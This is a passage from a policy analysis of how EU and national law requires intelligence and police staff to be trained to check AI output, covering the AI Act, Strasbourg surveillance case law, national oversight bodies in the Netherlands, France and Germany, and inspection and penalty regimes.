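The Law Enforcement Directive and Article 26(10) of the AI Act do not cover work done exclusively for national security, so neither can support a training rule for an intelligence service that does only such work. A duty for that service to train the people who check AI output has to come from human rights law, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI or national intelligence law.

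The provider's duties do not apply either. A company that sells a tool only for national security does not have to design it for human oversight or write the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. An analyst may therefore know less about the tool's errors than a detective would.

### Checking a lead instead of a match

The Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, work with bulk datasets, which can contain millions of records, mostly about people the services have no interest in. The responsible ministers describe the work in the AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). By combining data, the services can confirm or rule out that someone has ties to a hostile state, and so tap fewer phones.

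Suppose an AI tool did this first check on a million people, 20 of them saboteurs. If it flagged 90% of the saboteurs and only 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 18 saboteurs and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be saboteurs. These figures are invented, but any search for a few people in a very large dataset has this problem.

The analyst has to decide which of the 1,018 names deserve a closer look. The service may tap an innocent person's phone if she trusts the tool too much, or overlook a saboteur if she dismisses a name too quickly. The two saboteurs the tool missed are not among the names she reviews.

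A detective often learns whether a face match was right, because the suspect has an alibi or the case goes to trial, but an intelligence analyst may never find out. If a phone tap on a suspect reveals nothing, the suspect may be innocent or just careful. An intelligence service therefore can't work out from its real cases how many of the tool's errors its analysts catch.

Even after a lead is found to be false, someone has to trace it back to its origin. The Dutch oversight committee, the CTIVD, recommended that the services explore automated ways to follow data from its source to its final use. The ministers agreed but warned that the research would be complex and that storage capacity was a constraint.

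Some intelligence judgements are easier to score. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that did and did not occur, and their main fault was underconfidence. But unlike a forecast that a government will fall by June, a judgement that a man works for a foreign service has no date on which anyone can check it.

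For judgements of that kind, a service could add fictional people to a test copy of its data and count how many false links its analysts accept. Inspectors with security clearance could repeat the test, but outside researchers could not easily do so because the tool, the data and the targets are secret.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

The European Convention on Human Rights binds security services whether or not the AI Act applies to them. Article 8 protects private life, and the leading judgments on mass surveillance interpret that article.

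The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2021), examined the bulk interception of communications. It divided the process into four stages: the service collects the data, applies search terms ("selectors"), has analysts examine the results, and then keeps or shares them. The intrusion grows from stage to stage, so the Court required "end-to-end safeguards". It found three fundamental deficiencies in the British system:

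- no independent body authorised the interception;
- applications for a warrant did not include the categories of selectors;
- selectors linked to an individual did not need prior internal authorisation.

All three concern permission to search, not the skill of the person who reads the results. The Court also listed eight matters that national law must define clearly, including independent supervision, independent review afterwards, and the procedure for selecting, examining and using intercepted material. Training is not on the list, although it is hard to write a sound procedure for examining material without specifying who may do it.

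The British code of practice discussed in the case required regular mandatory training in the surveillance statute and the principles of necessity and proportionality for people who examined intercepted material. An analyst with this training would know when she may open a message, but not necessarily why a tool had wrongly linked someone to a network.

On the same day, the Court decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Although a Swedish court authorised interception in advance, the judges found a violation, again on grounds other than the analysts' competence. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require its services to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and lacked an effective review afterwards.

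The Court assesses a surveillance system as a whole. Good training could therefore count in a state's favour, but poor training alone would probably not be a violation if authorisation and supervision were strong. Both cases were about interception, so it is unclear how the Court would treat a state whose analysts routinely accepted false leads from AI.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

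The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 20, the convention's closest provision to a rule on training, requires states to encourage digital skills, including expert skills for the people responsible for identifying and reducing AI risks. It leaves the content and level of those skills to each state.

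Under Article 3(2), however, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A state could therefore ratify the convention without having to train its intelligence analysts under Article 20.

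In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, Schantz (2026) assessed a draft law on Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, for a civil liberties group. He argues that technical experts should test AI before the service uses it, citing Articles 12 and 16 of the convention, on reliability and risk management. The advice is sensible, but because of Article 3(2) the convention does not oblige Germany to follow it for intelligence work.

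### Three national systems

National law and oversight could fill the gap. The table draws on CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) for the Netherlands. For the other two countries, it draws partly on a retrospective by the French commission, the CNCTR (2025), and on Schantz's opinion.

| | Netherlands | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main oversight body | CTIVD | CNCTR | Independent Control Council |
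| Its role | Checks legality during and after operations | Advises the prime minister before surveillance, and inspects afterwards | Reviews certain BND measures in advance, and inspects afterwards |
| Access | Direct access to all relevant information and systems; staff must answer questions | Direct access by law to records and collected intelligence | Access by law to the BND's files and systems |
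| Technical capacity | May commission outside experts | 22 staff; the law reserves one of nine seats for an expert in electronic communications | Too little technical expertise, according to Schantz |

In September 2025, the CTIVD announced a study of AI and automated data analysis at both Dutch intelligence services. It wants an overall picture of how they use these methods and the risks to citizens' rights. It will decide after the study whether to investigate the lawfulness of that use.

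In its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), the CTIVD expects AI to make bulk datasets both more useful and more intrusive. The committee considered the legal safeguards adequate but found serious faults in how the services applied them. In several cases, staff had access to restricted datasets without authorisation, or after their authorisation had ended.

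In reply, the ministers promised better logs and pointed to investment in courses that teach staff to recognise bulk datasets and follow the right procedure. The CTIVD also helps train new staff and those who collect and process intelligence, but it uses the time to explain its own role. Neither document describes a course on judging the output of an AI tool.

One check before analysis has become weaker, so more depends on the analyst who reads the result. A separate Dutch body, the TIB, decides in advance whether the services may use certain powers. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a temporary law removed the TIB's check on automated analysis of one type of bulk data, and that law is the blueprint for the permanent reform. The institute adds that the current intelligence act has no heavier safeguards for more powerful analysis techniques.

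Since 2015, French law has let the intelligence services run automated programs on connection data to detect possible terrorist threats. Parliament made this power permanent in 2021 and extended it to web addresses. In 2024 it also allowed the programs to be used, on a trial basis, to detect foreign interference and threats to national defence. The CNCTR published studies on AI in 2023 and on these algorithms in 2024, and its topics for 2025 were proportionality and after-the-fact inspections.

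The French commission's workload is a reason for concern. In 2025, it gave 447 unfavourable opinions, about 0.4% of requests, which implies roughly 110,000 requests, or about 5,000 for each member of staff. Like a low override rate, the low refusal rate could mean either that the requests were sound or that the reviewers were too trusting.

The CNCTR noted in its *Annual Report* (2025) that the collection of computer data had more than doubled in five years, and it regretted continuing problems with oversight. The Assemblée nationale questioned the commission's president behind closed doors in 2025, at his request, so that he could speak freely.

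In Germany, most public detail concerns planned legislation. The interior ministry's draft of July 2026 would let the BND use self-learning systems, including for automated threat assessments of individuals. Schantz objects that the draft contains no rules on how a person should check the results, apart from limits on measures that a system triggers automatically. He warns of automation bias and proposes a documented plausibility check, in which the analyst records why a result is believable. For quality control, the draft provides only for spot checks.

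Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reports that the cabinet adopted a bill on 12 August 2026. Schantz criticised the earlier draft, so his points may not all apply to the bill. The bill was not yet in force in late August, according to *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026), which found no operational evidence on staffing, oversight capacity or the AI's performance. The public record therefore does not show whether the Independent Control Council could tell if an analyst was being careful.

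The July draft would also end the federal data protection commissioner's supervision of the BND's operations. Schantz regrets this because the commissioner's office had built up technical expertise that the Council lacks. The commissioner's position was already weak because the Federal Administrative Court would not let her enforce her inspection powers in court, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. The think tank interface had recommended the opposite, giving the commissioner power to issue binding orders to the services.

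### Is existing training enough?

Intelligence services can argue that they need no separate AI standard. They vet their staff, teach analysts to doubt their sources and have colleagues challenge each other's conclusions. Analysts already ask how an informant could know something, and many police officers would have to learn that habit to use a face-search tool. Oversight bodies can also enter the services' systems, while few bodies that inspect the police have such free access to police systems.

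Vetting is the least relevant of these safeguards because it tests whether someone is trustworthy, not whether they can spot a false link. The procedure can also fail. The CTIVD found that the AIVD did not routinely check whether staff with access to internationally classified information held a required certificate and had renewed it. A certificate for AI analysts would have the same weakness if nobody checked whether it had been renewed.

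Training in analytic methods is more relevant, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested a well-known technique meant to reduce confirmation bias. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it did not follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced the bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The experiment did not involve AI, but it is a reason not to assume that traditional training will protect analysts from a convincing AI result.

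AI also leads to mistakes that older training may not cover. For example, an analyst may treat links from two tools as independent confirmation when both tools used the same faulty dataset. An analyst trained to check whether two informants have spoken to each other could learn to check whether two tools share a data source, but only if the service tells her where each tool's data comes from.

British research supports some extra training. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, studied UK intelligence and assessment bodies. It found that AI was valuable to analysts but could worsen bias and uncertainty and make the limits of an assessment harder to explain. It recommended training for analysts and for the decision-makers who read their work, standard terms for uncertainty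 that comes from AI, and accreditation of the AI systems themselves. A minister who reads that an attack is "likely" should know whether that judgement depends on one tool's output. The findings may not fully apply to other countries, and the recommendations do not show that such training works.

The main argument for a stricter standard is secrecy. A person whom an intelligence analyst wrongly links to a sabotage network may never learn of it, so often no one outside the service can correct the mistake. A burglary suspect, by contrast, has a lawyer who can ask who checked the face match. The analyst's check therefore matters more than a police detective's, even though no EU rule requires the analyst to be competent at it.

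Parliament can require analysts to pass a test on the known errors of any tool they use. The rule need not name a tool, and the oversight body can inspect the tests in secret, so intelligence services would have a weak case if they objected that a public standard would reveal their methods. That objection is fair against the Slovenian proposal, published by EDRi, to list even national security systems in a public register, since an entry could warn a target.

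A separate standard seems justified, but it can be limited to a test before first use, a written reason for accepting or rejecting an important lead, and regular retesting with fictional cases. The services may already do all this. Too little is public to tell for any of the three countries, and a lack of published courses does not prove that analysts are untrained.

The Dutch already have a model for checking such a standard. To find out whether the services looked after their agents' mental welfare, the CTIVD had them analyse the problem and make improvements themselves. It drew up criteria, monitored the work and published its conclusions in November 2025. It could do the same for AI training, and the revision of the Dutch intelligence act is an opportunity to require it.

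## Supervising police use and enforcing the training duty

Unlike intelligence services, police forces will have an outside inspector under the AI Act. From 2 December 2027, the inspector can check whether a force using a new high-risk tool has assigned competent people to oversee it. For most older tools, these checks can begin on 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't specify how much competence is enough, so enforcement depends heavily on who the inspector is, what they can see and what they can do about a force that falls short.

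### Who inspects a police force

Member states can normally choose any kind of public entity as a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. For police systems, however, Article 74(8) requires them to choose either their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence under the Law Enforcement Directive. Such a body takes no instructions, so an interior ministry cannot act as the market surveillance authority for its own police.

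The exception covers biometric systems used for law enforcement, border management or justice, and everything in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III. Some police tools fall outside it, such as software that filters applications to join the police, which comes under point 4 and can be inspected by the ordinary authority. The control room's danger score could fall under two points, because it assesses a victim's risk (point 6) and helps decide how fast to send a patrol (point 5). If a state has a different authority for each point, the two authorities should agree which one leads before either visits.

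Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, as the privacy association IAPP notes. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that they did, but its count is mostly product regulators and includes Greece's recycling agency, so it gives little indication of who will inspect the police.

Spain's draft law, as CMS describes it, makes the AI supervisor AESIA responsible for the first five points of Annex III, so another body would have to supervise point 6, which covers law enforcement. Italy's main authority is its national cybersecurity agency, which is not a data protection authority and could inspect police systems only if it met the directive's conditions of independence.

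Germany assigned supervision of police AI in July 2026, almost a year late, through the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The act creates an independent chamber for police, border and justice AI systems at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks. The chamber consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents and must report to parliament every year.

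However, the chamber will not supervise most German police officers, because they work for the sixteen federal states. Under the act, each state designates the authorities that supervise its public bodies. The chamber covers federal forces, such as the Federal Police at the borders, so Germany could have seventeen authorities supervising police use of AI.

The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, an opinion on an earlier draft of the German implementing act, assessed the Bundesnetzagentur's role against the AI Act's requirement that authorities be independent and impartial. The final German act forbids the chamber to seek or take instructions, which answers the formal objection. But the chamber's three members also run the rest of the agency, where they have other duties and other dealings with the government.

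Belgium could supervise police use more simply because it already has a data protection authority just for the police, the Supervisory Body for Police Information, whose staff know the police databases. It is unclear whether Belgium had formally made this body responsible for police systems under the AI Act by early December 2026. If it does, one body could check a face search under both the AI Act and data protection law. A German federal force, by contrast, may have to deal with the chamber about its overseers and the data protection commissioner about its data.

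### What goes to the AI Office

The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems built on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under the amended Article 75, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the power applies when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. It also applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

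A police force that buys such a system therefore stays under national supervision. Suppose a force buys an assistant for assessing the reliability of evidence, and the seller also trained the underlying model. The AI Office checks whether the seller's instructions for use are good enough, and the national inspector checks whether officers can spot the assistant's mistakes. If the inspector finds that the instructions leave out a known failure, she must send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

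A police force that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for rating witnesses becomes a provider, but it remains under national supervision because somebody else developed the model. The position is less clear if a force develops both the model and the system. The legislators made an exception for systems "provided by law enforcement authorities", but limited the clause to systems that fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions. They probably meant that limit to apply only to the banks mentioned in the same clause. The ambiguity may never matter, because few forces will train a general-purpose model.

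The European Data Protection Supervisor inspects EU bodies such as Europol and Frontex.

### Going through an inspection

Suppose an inspector visits a police force in spring 2028 that started using a new face-search tool in January. EU market surveillance law lets her demand documents and make unannounced visits, and the AI Act extends these powers to deployers. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* also lists remote monitoring and access to the provider's data sets and source code, but she cannot learn from the code whether a detective can recognise a false match.

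| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Role descriptions and rotas | Who oversees the tool on a given night, and whether they may reject a result | Whether managers make rejecting a result difficult |
| Training records | Who attended, when, and what the course covered | Whether they can do the job |
| Instructions for use | What the provider expects overseers to know and do | Whether that is enough |
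| Logs | How officers used the tool in real cases | Whether their decisions were right |
| Test results | How many known errors the officers caught | Whether they would catch other kinds of error |
| Rights impact assessment | What oversight the force planned | Whether it happens |

An inspector from the supervising authority can start with the rota for one night last month. She asks who was overseeing the tool and looks for that name in the training records. If the overseer had no training, that is likely the clearest breach she will find. The role description should also say that the overseer may reject a match without a superior's permission. To find out whether this is true in practice, she has to ask an officer, preferably without the chief in the room, when they last rejected a match and what happened next.

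The dates in the training records matter most, because an update may have made an officer's training obsolete. Staff who cover for absent colleagues are worth checking first, because a force can easily forget to train them.

The *instructions for use* may set a benchmark, such as passing the vendor's test, in which case she can ask for the results. If the instructions are too vague to set one, the provider may have breached its own duty to give clear instructions, and she can pursue that separately.

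Logs are more useful for checking face search tools than most other tools. Under Article 12(3), a remote biometric identification system must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database it searched and who verified the result. It must also record the input for any search that led to a match, but need not do so for a search that found nobody. An inspector may therefore have no image to check whether the tool missed a suspect. Deployers need to keep the logs for only six months unless another law sets a different period, so an annual inspection could find that half the year's logs are gone.

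The danger score falls outside these special rules on biometric logs. Its log may show that someone overrode a score without showing who.

If the force has run tests with planted errors, the inspector should ask how many cases there were, who took part and when the force set the pass mark. If the force has no test results, it has not breached the Act for that reason alone, but she could ask the reviewers to work through cases she has prepared. No article expressly allows her to examine individual officers this way, though a force with little other evidence of their competence would be unwise to refuse.

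She should have the results of the rights impact assessment before she arrives. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it and to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. In the assessment, the force must describe how and how often it will use the tool, who may be affected, the specific risks, how people will oversee it and what the force will do if something goes wrong. If the force wrote that a trained detective will check every match, she can compare that with the rota.

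Since the amendment, a police force can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but an assessment written to protect a database may contain little about the risk of arresting the wrong person.

The documents will sometimes conflict. An officer may have a certificate and a very good appraisal but accept six of the inspector's ten false matches. The inspector should give most weight to how the officer handled the matches, but because ten matches are a small sample, she should retest the officer if the result is borderline.

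### What the EU rights agency found

Inspectors should not expect too much from the first impact assessments. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in law enforcement and four other fields. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters and business or legal risks, though some also looked for bias.

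The main law enforcement examples involved two kinds of system. One estimates whether a report to the police is false, mostly in theft or burglary cases where the person reporting might be trying to defraud an insurer. The other assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend, attack other prisoners or harm themselves. No law enforcement respondent mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. That omission is serious for the first system, because an officer who trusts a wrong result may treat a burglary victim as a fraudster.

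A deployer of the prison system cited two audits that had found no bias related to the variables the system uses. The audits are relevant to the system's fairness, but not to whether prison staff notice when it is wrong about a particular person. An expert who had helped develop a law enforcement system thought it fell outside the Act because it lacked autonomy. In several fields, people discussing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. An inspector may therefore have to decide whether a system is high-risk before asking about training.

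Respondents relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, particularly when nobody knows how the AI works in practice or how biased its overseers are. If a force relies on "an officer checks the result" for every risk in its assessment, the inspector has good reason to test those officers thoroughly.

Thirty-eight interviews across five fields cannot show how common these problems are in European policing. The agency finished the interviews in early 2025, before the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification, and police forces may be better prepared by 2028. But the agency's call for well-resourced inspectors will still be relevant, because its earlier research found that some data protection authorities were struggling to find the resources for their existing work.

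### What stays hidden

Article 78 of the Act excludes "sensitive operational data" from the information that national authorities exchange with each other and the Commission. The Act defines the term as data from police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. If a police force built its own tool, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

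The German act in the Bundesgesetzblatt also generally bars inspectors from collecting a public body's data if this would expose a source or classified material, although they may do so in an individual case if their work requires it. It does not allow the federal chamber to review whether police met the AI Act's conditions for ordering or carrying out a particular biometric search.

The second limit makes sense where a court has already authorised the search. But a police force might read it too broadly and refuse to show the chamber any individual case. The wording does not support this, because it refers to the conditions in Articles 5 and 26(10), not to the overseer's competence under Article 26(2). The inspector can also avoid much of this dispute by testing officers with images of volunteers, which reveal nothing about an investigation.

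The inspector can open the non-public police section of the EU database, but she may not learn much from it. FRA points out that a provider claiming the exception for minor tasks does not have to register there which condition it relies on or why. To find out, she has to ask for its written assessment. Police forces also do not have to publish a summary of their rights impact assessments in the database, so a defence lawyer cannot look up what checks the force promised.

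Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, can obtain more information. CMS counts 208 of them, with 20 each in Germany and Belgium and only one in Hungary. Suppose an equality body hears that a police face-search tool keeps misidentifying Roma men. Under the amended Article 77, it can ask the market surveillance authority for the force's training records and impact assessment. If the body needs them for its work, the authority must provide them without undue delay, obtaining them from the force if necessary.

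Under the amendment, rights bodies get these documents through the market surveillance authority. This helps a small equality body that would struggle to get an answer from a police force, but it also means that an authority that has neglected a force can delay a body that wants to examine it. Recital 36 partly addresses this problem by letting rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the force directly. If the documents are not enough, a rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system, though that would not test the reviewers.

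The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement, but they will probably be less useful against the police. A man questioned about a burglary may never learn that facial recognition software flagged him as a possible match, so inspectors cannot wait for him to complain.

### Fines and other penalties

A deployer that breaches Article 26, including the training duty, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A police force has no turnover in the usual sense, so €15 million is the relevant maximum. But under Article 99(8), each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

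Germany's law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, rules out fines against federal and state public bodies for breaches of the AI Act. It also creates a fine of up to €50,000 for failing to carry out a rights impact assessment, a breach that the AI Act's own list of fines does not cover. Only private organisations can be fined for this, such as a company that provides a public service.

Other states' choices are harder to establish, but data protection law suggests how much they could differ. Ireland caps GDPR fines on public bodies at €1 million unless the bodies are acting as businesses, and Sweden caps them at 10 million kronor. Neither cap automatically applies to fines under the AI Act.

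Article 4, on AI literacy, is also missing from the Act's list of fines. A member state could add a penalty, since Article 99(1) covers any infringement, but Germany has not. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises even for breaches that are not on the list. In theory, a chatbot company could therefore be fined for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while a German police force could not.

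There is a reasonable case against fining the police. The money moves from one public budget to another, and the force may cover the fine by cutting training that was already inadequate. But a chief who faces no penalty can ignore the inspector's letter. An order to stop using the tool until the reviewers pass a test seems better than either a fine or no penalty. It protects suspects immediately, and the force can end it by training its staff.

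Germany has slowed such orders by requiring the inspector to notify a public body's supervisory authority and give it reasonable time to comment before acting against that body. In an emergency, the inspector can skip this step for most public bodies, but not for law enforcement authorities. If control room officers are misreading the danger score, they may continue to do so while the interior ministry prepares its comments.

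### Same tool, different verdict

Suppose police forces in two neighbouring countries buy the same face-search tool in January 2028. The vendor's instructions require only a two-hour training video. Both forces show it to their reviewers, and in tests with prepared cases each team accepts 30 out of 100 false matches.

The first inspector decides that people who accept so many wrong faces lack the ability, set out in Article 14(4), to interpret the tool's output correctly. She orders the force to stop using the tool until they improve. The second inspector notes that the force followed the instructions and that no EU rule sets a pass mark, and he closes the file. The first has the better argument, because a vendor's instructions cannot lower what Article 26(2) requires. But it is her own judgement that 30% is too much, and a third inspector might have accepted that rate after seeing how hard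 the cases were.

The same could happen to two police forces within Germany if they are supervised by the authorities of different federal states. The Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre is meant to encourage consistent answers and can recommend how to carry out inspections. That will help if the states follow its recommendations.

CMS hopes that the EU safeguard procedure in Article 81 will solve most such differences. The procedure lets an authority or the Commission object to another authority's measure against an AI system, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This is unlikely to help here, because the first inspector's complaint is about one force's staff, not a product fault that affects other countries, and the second inspector has taken no measure to object to. Agreement is more likely to come from the Commission's guidelines on Article 26, the AI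 Board or, eventually, the Court of Justice.

The effect on criminal trials may be limited. The AI Act does not exclude evidence just because an untrained officer reviewed it, so national courts will mostly apply their own rules on admissibility. A face match is also usually only a lead, and by trial the prosecution should have stronger evidence, such as fingerprints or stolen goods. A defence lawyer can still use the first inspector's findings to challenge a match from the second force. If the match is the main evidence, the court should ask how often the officer who reviewed it is wrong.

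The greater risk comes before the trial. Under the Prüm II Regulation, the searching country confirms a match. If the second force searches the first country's photographs, its lenient reviewers therefore decide whose identity data to request. The first inspector's higher standard does not protect the people in her own country's files from the second force's mistakes.

Forces that work together can reduce this risk without waiting for their inspectors to agree. Before sending officers to an address, each force could have its own tested reviewer recheck any match it receives, without seeing the first verdict. If the first force's reviewers improve until they accept only 10% of false matches, and the two teams' mistakes are independent, a second review could cut the 30 errors in 100 to about three.
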